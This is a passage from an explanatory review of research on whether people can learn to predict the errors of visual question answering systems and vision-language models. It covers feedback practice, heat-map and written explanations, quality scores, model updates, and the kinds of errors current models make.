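The pattern of errors was also unusually easy to see, because the diagrams ran in order of complexity and the tool failed on the simple ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool whose abilities differ from theirs as long as they can tell where it fails, as with a calculator. On this view, people who know nothing about a system start by assuming that it will find hard what humans find hard, and they can drop that assumption when the system's behaviour shows them a clearer pattern.

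### The rules that workers described

Chandrasekaran and colleagues invited comments after each task and published a selection, in which some workers described how they guessed whether Vicki would be right. One worker, who had practised with feedback on animal photographs, guessed that Vicki was right whenever it "could see the face of the animal". Another, from a group that also saw explanations, thought that Vicki could handle a few people in an image but not a large group.

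The most revealing comments are about umbrellas. One worker, who got no feedback, thought that Vicki was more likely to be right the brighter the colour, and was unsure about umbrellas of several colours. Another, who did get feedback, thought that Vicki answered with the brightest colour in the picture. These rules give different predictions for a bright yellow umbrella in front of an even brighter red bus. The first predicts that Vicki will be right, because the umbrella is easy to see, and the second predicts that it will answer "red" and be wrong. The second worker's theory of how Vicki produced its answers was close to the truth, since Vicki tended to name the dominant colour of a scene.

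The rule about crowds is only partly right, for a similar reason. Large groups are hard for people to count too, so a worker could arrive at the rule without learning anything about Vicki. A worker who followed it would correctly predict failure on a photograph of forty people, but would have no reason to expect failure on a photograph of five, where Vicki goes wrong because of its habit of answering "2". The rule about faces may also reflect what people find difficult, because an animal facing the camera is easier for a person to identify too.

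In knowledge prediction, one worker studied montages of images for which Vicki gave the same answer, and noticed that Vicki answered "noon" or "morning" to the question about time if there was food in the picture, even when the food was clearly breakfast. Such a rule links something visible to a particular answer, which a person can then check against the scene. It does not depend on how hard the question is.

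These comments are weak evidence. Workers wrote them after the task, the researchers chose which to print, and they did not compare the workers' rules with their scores. People also readily see patterns in noise, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues say they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" themselves when they tried the versions with explanations. One worker who had both feedback and explanations found "no rhyme or reason" in Vicki's successes.

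## Can people learn where a system fails?

Practice with feedback raised people's accuracy at predicting Vicki's failures from about 63% to about 76%. This is a large gain from only 50 practice items, but part of it may come from people learning how often Vicki gets a question right rather than which images it gets wrong.

### The practice experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose seven questions that each occur more than 100 times in the validation part of the VQA dataset. The questions were about the weather, the time, the room, the kind of animal, the colour of an umbrella, the number of people and what the people were doing. The experimenters paired each question with 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the other 50 for the test. Each worker saw only one question, which made it easier to notice trends in Vicki's answers.

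One group received instant feedback during practice. After each prediction, workers doing failure prediction learned whether Vicki had been right, and those doing knowledge prediction learned what Vicki had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier images. A comparison group worked through all 100 images without feedback. Neither group got feedback during the test.

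For failure prediction, the experimenters used images that people had originally asked the question about. For knowledge prediction, they drew images at random, so most question-image pairs made no sense. Ray and colleagues had found in 2016 that the question is irrelevant to the image in about 79% of such pairs.

| Test score | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
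| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Always predicting "correct" | 58.29% | – |
| Always giving Vicki's commonest answer overall ("no") | – | 13.4% |
| Always giving Vicki's commonest answer to that question | – | 31.43% |

Each human score is the average of only 14 people, two for each question. Both groups worked on the same seven questions, so easier questions can't explain the gain.

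Chandrasekaran and colleagues report the workers' raw accuracy at predicting failures, but not how many of the system's errors they caught. Given the base rate of errors, the workers' balanced accuracy must have been between 55% and 68% without feedback and between 71% and 79% with it. The low end of each range assumes that all the workers' mistakes were errors they missed, and the high end assumes that all were correct answers they flagged as errors. The ranges do not overlap, so feedback improved balanced accuracy too.

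Two researchers also tried a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback. One worked on VQA and scored 80%, and the other worked on computer vision but not on VQA and scored 60%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this an anecdote but also conclude from it that familiarity with Vicki "clearly" plays a critical role. Two people are too few to show that, and if the short version had 20 items, for example, their scores would differ by only four correct predictions.

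### What did the workers learn?

The clearest examples come from knowledge prediction. Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the image showed. Workers who got feedback could discover this pattern and did considerably better on such questions than workers who got none.

Newcomers did not know what sort of answer Vicki would give to "What time is it?" One worker who got no feedback thought Vicki could only "round to the nearest number", as if it were reading a clock, but its most common answer was "daytime". Feedback narrowed the 1,000 possible answers to a few periods of the day, which workers could then connect with what they saw in the pictures. They still had to get the wording exactly right, and one worker who had both feedback and explanations complained of losing points over the difference between "night" and "night time".

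The plausible answers to "How many people are there?" are obvious from the start. For this question, workers learned that Vicki was bad at detailed counting and that it answered from the rough layout of the scene. To predict Vicki's answer, a worker who counts carefully therefore has to stop relying on their own count.

Most of this learning seems to have happened quickly. Workers with feedback averaged 49.3% during practice, close to their 51.1% on the test. If they had started at the untrained level of 21% and improved steadily over all 50 practice images, their practice average would have been about 36%. To average 49.3%, they would have had to reach 51.1% after about six images. The estimate is rough because the practice images may have been easier than the test images, but it suggests that workers mainly learned patterns that become noticeable after a few examples.

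### Practice with montages

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried to make the patterns easier to see. Another 14 workers practised knowledge prediction on montages of 4 to 16 images for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed that answer, saw whether they were right, and then took the usual test with single images.

| Type of practice | Score in practice | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
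| Single images | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Montages | 68.7% | 41.6% |

Montages made practice easier but the test harder. The researchers think this happened because looking for what a group of images has in common interferes with noticing patterns in individual images.

A montage also leaves the person less to work out. Suppose a photograph shows a plate of food beside a dark window. Someone who sees only this image has to decide whether the food or the window will determine Vicki's answer, "noon" or "night". In a montage where every image contains food but only one has a dark window, the answer is much easier to guess. Workers who practised on montages had little experience of weighing one cue against another, which every test image required.

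They had still learned something, because 41.6% is about twice the untrained score and ten points above the score for always giving Vicki's most common answer to the question. But the method with the higher scores during practice was the worse of the two.

### Where Vicki fails, or only how often?

Since each worker saw only one question, workers could easily get better at predicting failure without learning anything about the images. Suppose Vicki answers a worker's question correctly for only 30% of the images. A worker who notices during practice that Vicki is usually wrong can predict failure on all 50 test items and score about 70%.

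Working out how much of the gain this could explain requires the score for always predicting the more common outcome for each question, which neither the 2017 paper nor the 2018 paper reports. The published 58.29% is the score for predicting success on all seven questions, including any that Vicki usually gets wrong.

If r₁ to r₇ are the shares of images on which Vicki answers each question correctly, the missing baseline is

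B = (1/7) × Σ max(r, 1 − r).

B equals 58.29% if Vicki is right at least half the time on every question, and is higher if Vicki is usually wrong on some questions. The two sets of success rates below are invented, but both average 58.29%.

| | Success rates on the seven questions | B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of similar difficulty | 70%, 66%, 62%, 58%, 54%, 50%, 48% | 58.9% |
| Questions of very different difficulty | 90%, 86%, 84%, 46%, 40%, 34%, 28% | 73.1% |

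In the second case, workers could ignore the images and still score 73.1%, slightly below the 75.75% that workers achieved with feedback. Researchers couldn't detect this by calculating balanced accuracy over all the questions together, because predicting that every answer to the four hard questions is wrong would catch 86% of the errors and give a balanced accuracy of 75%. They would have to calculate it for each question separately, because then anyone who always makes the same prediction for a question scores 50% on it.

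The true rates could well differ greatly. Lu and colleagues' model did about twice as well on yes/no questions as on number questions, and the seven questions included one of each.

The result therefore shows that feedback helps people predict failures more accurately, but it is weak evidence that they learn to tell which images will cause a failure. Knowledge prediction provides better evidence that people learn about particular images, because workers with feedback beat the equivalent baseline of 31.43% by almost 20 points. But these workers had the advantage of seeing Vicki's answers, which workers in failure prediction never saw. Someone who learns only that Vicki was wrong about a photograph of five people can't tell whether it answered "2" or "12", so they have less chance of finding the pattern behind the error.

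Researchers can separately test whether people know how often a system is right, which is useful in itself. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how accurately an AI agent would answer questions on topics such as art, cities and mathematics, and then saw its actual accuracy.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) includes a kind of comparison missing from the experiments with Vicki, although AI models rather than people made the predictions. The researchers asked 26 models that process both images and text to predict their own accuracy on 11 kinds of visual question. When the models had a record of 15 past answers to the same kind of question, the average error of their predictions fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. Simply repeating the success rate in the record did about as well, so the improvement doesn't necessarily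 show greater self-knowledge.

### Which error regions can people learn?

How much people can learn also depends on the system's errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a game in which they decided exactly where an AI system would fail. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line. For each object, the AI, called Marvin, recommended whether to treat it as defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

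Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Unlike in failure prediction, workers saw the recommendation, but they couldn't check it. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so the only way to score well was to learn where Marvin failed.

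On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played more rounds. Bansal and colleagues followed one worker whose version of Marvin failed on all small circles, whatever their colour. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker then learned to distrust those too, but later accepted another wrong recommendation on a small red one. The worker settled on the full rule only about halfway through the game, long after the evidence for it had appeared, because they had treated colour as part of the pattern.

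Workers learned simpler error regions more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed only on red squares, for example, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. In three versions, Marvin made errors only inside the error region, failing on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects there. Workers improved with practice in all three, though less consistent errors made learning harder. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it. Workers hardly improved in this version, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

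The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Accepting a recommendation outside the region earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed there, but an average of only 1 cent when it failed on 15% of those objects (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who had learned the region perfectly might still have pressed the button to avoid the occasional 16-cent loss. The study may also overstate how well people learn in general. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless participants. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn.

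The results suggest that it is hard to learn where Vicki fails. A photograph has far more features than a coloured shape, and no simple rule separates Vicki's errors from its correct answers, since even its habitual answers are sometimes right. Each worker had to learn about only one question, and people who had to learn about all seven at once would probably have learned less about each. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

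A person's own knowledge also matters. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 people from Prolific with varying knowledge of French. Participants heard French passages, saw a machine translation and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI system then used the finished text to answer a question. Participants earned points if the answer was right, but each request for a professional translation reduced the reward.

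Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved over the 16 passages, but those with basic French struggled to improve. The basic French speakers tended to request more translations, which protected them from wrong answers but lost them points. In general, people easily learned to notice incomplete or unnatural English and errors from noisy or similar-sounding speech. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue, even though they knew that every passage would be about sport or science and the system did worse on sport.

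Han and colleagues' participants saw the system's output, so their task differed from failure prediction, and the group with basic French had only 13 people. But the results are relevant to the birdwatcher, who, unlike the workers who practised with Vicki, doesn't know the correct answer. If people without that knowledge learn more slowly, as the results suggest, a birdwatcher should expect to gain less from practice than those workers did.

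### What happens when the system changes?

What people learn about a system can become outdated when its developers update it. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse after an update made it more accurate. The new version failed on inputs where users had learned to trust the old one. The researchers measured the compatibility of the two versions as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

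Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and a user has learned to check the other 20. The new version answers 90 correctly, but 8 of its 10 errors are on items that the old version got right. It therefore still answers 72 of the old version's 80 correct items correctly, so compatibility is 90%. The new version makes half as many errors, but a user who keeps checking the same 20 items now misses eight errors, whereas before they missed none.

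Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that performance recovers once people have learned how the new version behaves, but that the period before that can be dangerous in fields such as medicine. His argument is mainly conceptual and relies on Bansal's group for experimental evidence. He adds that hospitals may update their copies of the same system separately, using local data. A doctor who has learned where the system fails at one hospital could be wrong about it at another.

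People may also not realise they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues were more optimistic, remarking in their 2017 paper that people's performance at both prediction tasks generalised from one VQA model to another in "informal studies". They did not name the second model or give any scores, and they left the remark out of the 2018 paper.

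The remark could be true without contradicting the research on updates. Many VQA models of the time learned from the same data as Vicki, so a person who had learned Vicki's habits could have used them to predict another such model. That knowledge would be less useful for predicting a model trained on data in which those habits no longer produced correct answers. If so, what people learn about one system helps them predict another to the extent that the two make the same errors. The informal studies do not show how similar the two models were.

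Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed that people go through a new familiarisation stage after every major update, rather than relying on this kind of transfer. In their experiment, a failure-prediction session took about ten minutes and covered one question.

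## Do explanations of the system's workings help?

Explanations of a system's workings have mostly failed to help people predict an answer they can't see. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in 2018, and none helped people predict Vicki's failures or its exact answers. Several later studies found a benefit, but in most of them people had information that the 2018 workers lacked, such as the answer itself or a clue from a second model about whether the answer was wrong.

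### The three aids

One aid was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence. Vicki gives each of its 1,000 possible answers a probability, and workers saw the five highest as bars without the answers' names. They therefore couldn't check the leading answer against the photograph and had only the shape of the chart to go on. One tall bar and four short ones meant that Vicki gave one answer a much higher probability than any other, and five similar bars meant that no answer stood out.

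Another explanation was the attention map, which shows how much weight Vicki gives to each part of an image. Workers also saw which words of the question carried the most weight. For "What color is the umbrella?", they could check whether Vicki gave more weight to the umbrella or to a bus behind it.

The remaining aid was a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that starts from an answer and works back to the parts of the image that favoured it. Let vₙₖ be the k-th number in the model's description of location n, and let y be the score of Vicki's top answer. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly y responds to small changes in the k-th number, averaged over all M locations:

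wₖ = (1/M) Σₙ ∂y/∂vₙₖ

It then gives each location a heat of

hₙ = max(0, Σₖ wₖvₙₖ).

In a Grad-CAM map, a location is hot if it contains features that raise the score of a particular answer. Attention weights, by contrast, are an intermediate step in computing whatever answer the system gives. In principle, a Grad-CAM map could help people spot a wrong answer. If the question is about the color of an umbrella and all the heat is on a red bus, they could reasonably guess that the system's answer is "red".

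### No benefit in any arrangement

The workers did the same tasks as in the practice experiment. They saw the explanation before making each prediction. The team tried three arrangements.

| Practice | Test | Comparison group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and explanation | Explanation | Feedback only | No |
| Neither | Explanation | Neither | No |
| Feedback and explanation | Nothing | Feedback only | No |

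After finding that explanations added nothing to feedback, the team tested whether they helped people who had never had feedback. The team also tested whether seeing explanations during practice helped workers understand the model well enough to predict it later without them. The team found no improvement in failure prediction or knowledge prediction in either test. The groups were small, so the experiment is better evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

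The confidence bars probably contained little information that workers could use to predict Vicki's failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict those failures from the same five confidences, and it was right 61.43% of the time, compared with 58.29% for always predicting "correct".

The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A network given the question and the map predicted Vicki's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and a general description of the image. But these networks learned from two-thirds of the dataset's validation questions, while each worker had 50 practice images. Workers may have had too few examples to learn what the maps meant.

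With so few examples, people can also easily see a pattern that isn't there, as the researchers did when they tried the tasks themselves. If the heat lies near the edge of the photograph in three practice items and Vicki gets all three wrong, a worker might conclude that heat at the edge means failure. Applying that rule in the test could make their predictions less accurate.

### Looking in the right place

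One worker who had both feedback and explanations complained that Vicki could be looking at the right spot and still guess wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found that this is a general problem with attention maps. They asked people to predict when a newer VQA system would fail, with or without a map. People were right 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% of the time with ordinary attention maps.

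To find out why, the researchers compared the maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. They scored each map's relevance by how closely its ranking of 49 image regions matched the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. People predicted success more often when relevance was high, but relevance barely differed between right and wrong answers, averaging 0.32 when the system was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

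In the paper's example, a system is given a photograph of a dump truck and asked "What kind of truck is this?" The attention map highlights the truck, but the system answers "pickup". Questions like this name the object to look at, so a system can easily find it and still misjudge it. Similarly, for a counting question, a map that covers all five people in a photograph doesn't show whether the system will answer "5" or "2".

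Ray and colleagues therefore added a second kind of heat map, the error map. They trained another network to predict whether the VQA system would fail, using the image, the question, the attention weights and the scores of the possible answers. They then applied Grad-CAM to this network's prediction of failure, so the hot parts of an error map are those that led it to predict a wrong answer. Unlike the attention maps, the error maps differed noticeably depending on whether the system's answer was wrong (average relevance 0.28) or right (0.21).

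The paper reports people's accuracy separately for the system's right and wrong answers, which directly gives the detection and false-flag rates. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from those rates.

| Maps shown | Raw accuracy | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 49.6% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
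| Error map and the most informative attention map | 60.0% | 60.4% | 40.5% | 60.0% |
| Error map and an attention map trained to resemble human attention | 60.1% | 55.1% | 34.8% | 60.1% |

Error maps raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which does not support the abstract's figure of "an expected 30%". The group in the third row detected 11 points more of the errors, a real improvement, but also flagged more correct answers as wrong. The paper reports no significance test for the accuracy gains, and the groups judged different numbers of image-question pairs, so differences between the pairs could account for some of a 3-point gain.

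An error map is also a roundabout way to tell people what the second network predicts. Ray and colleagues report that this network is about 70% accurate. A person who ignored the maps and copied its predictions would probably have done better than the people who studied the maps.

### Aids for predicting an image classifier

Heat maps have worked better for systems that only label images. Folke and colleagues asked people to predict how a classifier would label ordinary images and adversarial ones, which tend to fool classifiers. They tested two aids, examples and saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier's decision. Both helped people catch errors, and the maps helped more. Giving people both aids helped less than the sum of their separate benefits, possibly because both corrected the same mistaken assumption that the classifier sees what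 a person sees.

The results probably differ from those for VQA because a classifier can name anything in the picture. If the map highlights a bird's shadow and not the bird, a person can guess that the label will describe the shadow. A VQA question usually specifies the subject, so the highlighted area is less useful for predicting the answer.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* gave participants similar images as an aid. The classifier decided whether photographs were about baseball, and most of those that weren't showed other sports. It worked from 4,096 numbers describing each image. The researchers compressed these numbers into two coordinates, plotted all the images on a flat map, and showed participants the four images closest to the one they were judging. If a photograph of a football match is among baseball photographs on that map, the classifier may well mistake it for baseball.

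The 149 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, judged three blocks of 20 images. After each prediction, they learned how the classifier had labelled the image. Everyone did the first block without seeing neighbours, and one group then saw neighbours in the other two blocks.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
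| With neighbours after the first block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting "correct" | 14 | 14 | 14 |

By the last block, the neighbours added 1.5 correct predictions in 20, or 7.5 percentage points, which put participants just ahead of someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right. Participants did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's label. They seem to have treated the neighbours as votes, which also fits the finding that their own labelling of the images got worse.

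These participants did not need to understand much about how the classifier worked, because the neighbours gave them direct, though fallible, evidence of which label it would choose. Vicki's confidence bars and attention maps did not provide comparable evidence of its answers.

### Ranking question types after seeing the answers

The largest reported benefit from attention maps comes from the ranking experiment by Alipour and colleagues, in which participants could see the system's top five answers. For each of two VQA systems, ten people saw attention maps and another ten did not. Participants ranked the four question types by how well the system handled them, and their score was the correlation between their ranking and the true one.

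| System | Final correlation without maps | Final correlation with maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (SVQA) | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Newer design (SOBERT) | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.000000037 |

If this is the standard rank correlation, then with four types it equals 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a type's true rank and the rank a person gave it. Swapping two neighbouring types gives 0.8, and two separate swaps give 0.6. On that scale, the maps made almost no difference for the older system, but for the newer one they reduced people's errors from the equivalent of about two such swaps to less than one.

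There are reasons to doubt the size of that second result. The newer system answered 88.35% of action questions and 86.63% of attribute questions correctly, a difference too small for anyone to learn reliably from 25 examples of each. Someone who knew the rest of the ranking but had to guess the order of these two would be right half the time and average 0.9, slightly less than the group with maps scored. The tiny p-value also probably overstates the certainty, because each group consisted of ten people who gave rankings repeatedly.

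People in the map groups also did extra work. They looked at the map before they saw the answers, and rated how helpful it was on every trial. This gave them another reason to think about how the system would do, which may have improved their rankings even if the maps were uninformative. Alipour and colleagues had no group that did similar work without a map.

Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't contradict the 2018 result. People who saw the answers only had to keep track of successes and failures, whereas the 2018 workers had to predict which photographs Vicki would get wrong.

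### Explanations in words

Some VQA systems also write a sentence explaining their answer. In the experiment by Sieker and colleagues, these explanations made people think better of systems that had just answered wrongly. The researchers chose items that a system answered correctly from the colour image and wrongly from a greyscale version. Participants always saw the colour image. If explanations helped people see a system's limits, readers should have noticed that the system had trouble with colour in particular.

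Instead, their ratings of every ability went up. The figures below are for the greyscale items, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each is the average of the published means for the four combinations of system and image set.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
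| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations hid the defect because the systems could guess colours from context. One system, given a greyscale photograph and asked about the season, answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no colour information, but trees are usually green. The systems that answered questions about photographs had learned from human explanations, so their explanations sounded like a person's reasons, whether or not they reflected how the system reached its answer.

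Explanations raised people's ratings of the systems, but the ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, so "illusion of competence", the phrase in the paper's title, is a little strong. Even participants who saw no explanation rated the systems lower on colour than on shapes, materials and scenes, so the wrong answers alone gave them some idea of the problem. Explanations widened the gap between the ratings for colour and shape on computer-generated images of simple objects, but narrowed it on photographs. These results suggest that the explanations improved people's opinion of the systems without reliably showing them where the systems fail.

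### When people can't see the image

In these experiments, people could compare an answer or an explanation with the picture, but the blind user and the robot operator can't. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation. Participants saw a question, a system's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. The system was LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text.

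Explanations alone mainly made people more willing to decide. In a side study, participants first saw only the question and answer, and could choose "unsure". Averaged over the seven groups who judged one set of questions, 71% of responses were "unsure" before the explanation appeared and 24% were afterward. Among people who did decide, accuracy rose only from about 59% to 60%, which is better than guessing because half of the answers were wrong.

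He and colleagues then added a score for the quality of the explanation. It combines two measures:

- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that are true. GPT-4o, a stronger model, turns the claims into yes/no questions and answers them from the image.
- Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other options. A language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option, and the score is the chosen option's share of the total support.

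In one example, LLaVA is asked what time of day a photograph shows and answers "noon", but the correct answer is "afternoon". Its explanation cites shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak and a clock on a building, but doesn't say what time the clock shows. Half of the explanation's visual claims pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", so contrastiveness is only 0.57. Multiplying the two gives about 0.29, a low score that suggests the answer may be wrong. Someone who couldn't see the image would not have been able to tell this from the explanation's confident wording.

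The main experiment used 100 multiple-choice questions, of which LLaVA had answered 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly. Each condition had 30 Prolific participants, who gave 300 judgments in all. The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the answer and explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
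| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| The combined quality score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The 11.1% improvement in accuracy and 15.4% reduction in false belief in the abstract are therefore percentage-point changes. The relative changes are about 19% and 25%.

The random scores, which served as a control, cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points even though they contained no information. Roughly two-thirds of the 15.4-point drop could therefore have come from simply seeing a number that was sometimes low. But random scores also led people to reject more right answers, and accuracy stayed about the same. Only the real score reduced both kinds of mistake. The score's name made little difference, and scores that tracked correctness more closely tended to help people more.

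This is the clearest benefit in any of these studies, and it comes from a second model that checked the image for the person. In the same team's tests on 500 questions of this kind, GPT-4o answered 91.0% correctly and LLaVA 69.6%. A user who could send the image to GPT-4o for checking might do better to ask GPT-4o the question directly. Smaller models also produced usable visual fidelity scores, so the method doesn't strictly depend on a stronger checker, but the researchers did not test those scores on people, and they leave tests with blind users to future work.

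### How far do the tasks explain the differences?

| Study | Image visible? | Answer visible? | Aid | What people judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Yes | No | Confidence bars, attention maps or Grad-CAM | Whether Vicki would be right, or its exact answer | None found |
| Ray and colleagues | Yes | No | Attention maps | Whether the system would be right | None found |
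| Ray and colleagues | Yes | No | Attention and error maps | Whether the system would be right | About 3 points more accurate |
| Folke and colleagues | Yes | No | Saliency maps, examples or both | A classifier's label | Caught more errors |
| *Won't you see my neighbor?* | Yes | Only after predicting | Four similar images | A classifier's label | 7.5 points more accurate in the last block |
| Alipour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Attention maps | Order of the system's strengths | Correlation up by 0.05 and 0.31 |
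| Sieker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Written explanation | The system's abilities | Higher ratings despite wrong answers |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Quality score with a written explanation | Whether the answer was right | 11.1 points more accurate |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks. In the two most similar experiments, people saw the image but not the answer, and ordinary attention maps for a VQA system did not help them. The ranking experiment measured something that people could work out from the answers they saw. The quality scores helped people who could not see the image. They would probably help much less on easy questions if people could see the image, because they could then check the answer themselves.

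The tasks don't explain why heat maps helped people predict a classifier's errors but not Vicki's. One plausible reason is that a classifier can name anything in the picture. Another is that adversarial images are specially selected, and people start with badly mistaken expectations about them, so they have more to gain from the maps. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same kind of map on both kinds of system, with ordinary and adversarial images for each.

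## Do the findings hold for present-day systems?

Nobody appears to have repeated the failure-prediction experiment with a current vision-language model. In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) note that research on trust in these models rarely involves users. Of the few exceptions they name, the closest to that experiment is work by Mehrotra and colleagues on whether people would let a model estimate calories from photographs of food. But willingness to delegate is an imperfect measure of how accurate people expect a model to be, because they can decline to hand over a task even when they expect the machine to do it better.

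The evidence on present-day systems is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from text questions. It suggests that people would still fail to predict many errors on questions that look easy, but could do better on questions that people also find hard.

### Which errors have become rare?

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had nine models describe 200 pictures. Half were everyday photographs from MS-COCO, which also supplied the photographs for the VQA dataset, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers also described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard for judging the models.

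The four older models, from 2017 to 2022, described the film frames worse than the lowest-ranked people. The five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked people on both kinds of picture. These newer models did about as well on another 100 pictures that had never been online, so they had probably not just memorised the film frames.

The researchers sorted the errors into five types and measured how similar descriptions with each type were to the best human description. Descriptions without errors had an average similarity of 0.71.

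| Type of error | What the model does | Similarity | In newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Misses a relevant object | 0.41 | Rare |
| Recognition | Mistakes an object for something else | 0.41 | Rare |
| Hallucination | Mentions an object that isn't there | 0.38 | Rare |
| Scene understanding | Recognises an object but leaves it out | 0.47 | Rare |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the picture than people do | 0.56 | Still occurs |

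The researchers looked for spatial dependence errors by covering a third of the picture at a time and checking how much the descriptions changed. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, people and the model were relying on different parts of the picture.

Murlidaran and Eckstein conclude that the newer models have "almost eliminated" the other four types in these pictures. That is good evidence about describing scenes but weaker evidence about answering questions. A model describing a scene can write "a crowd", but a model asked "How many people are there?" has to give a number. The researchers also looked for errors in the newer models only where a description differed from the human ones, so they would not have found miscounts that occur only when a model is asked for a number. They cite work by Tong and colleagues,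 who did use questions and found that such models still struggled with counting, orientation and spatial relations.

Perception errors are still common when models fail harder tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts at tasks that require intuitive visual reasoning. The most frequent causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Misreading the picture was also the largest category of error in *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from a picture.

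These results are compatible with the study of scene descriptions because they are shares of all failures, not failure rates. A model may rarely overlook anything important in an ordinary scene even if most of its failures come from overlooking something.

### Do the remaining errors look hard to people?

Many of the findings probably don't hold for present-day systems. Someone who immediately spots the detail that decides the answer has little reason to suspect that the system will miss it. Predicting which part of a photograph the system will rely on is even harder, because nothing in the photograph shows this.

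Studies that directly compare which questions are hard for people and for models give conflicting results. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) set each question's difficulty level by how many of three Mechanical Turk workers answered it correctly. Models generally did worse at higher difficulty levels, though not always. In *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), by contrast, models' accuracy on visual reasoning was fairly even across levels of human difficulty, and the models did worse than people on the easier questions.

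Three workers give only a crude measure of difficulty. If 70% of people can answer a question, all three workers will get it right about a third of the time, and it will then count as easy. But such errors would weaken a trend rather than create one, so the trend in the first study is probably real for its questions. The two studies used different material, and how hard people find a question may be a better guide for some kinds of question than for others.

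*Human-Aligned Bench* also recorded which wrong options tempt people. Models chose those options less often on the easier questions than on the hardest ones. Imagining how a person might go wrong is therefore less helpful for predicting a model's error on easier questions, where people are also less likely to expect one.

Current models share many of their errors, which could make those errors easier for people to learn. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on 17,056 questions about images. It counted a model as wrong on a question only if the model failed all three attempts. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models make equally many errors, about half of each model's errors are shared. When both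 failed, they failed for the same kind of reason in up to 71–76% of cases.

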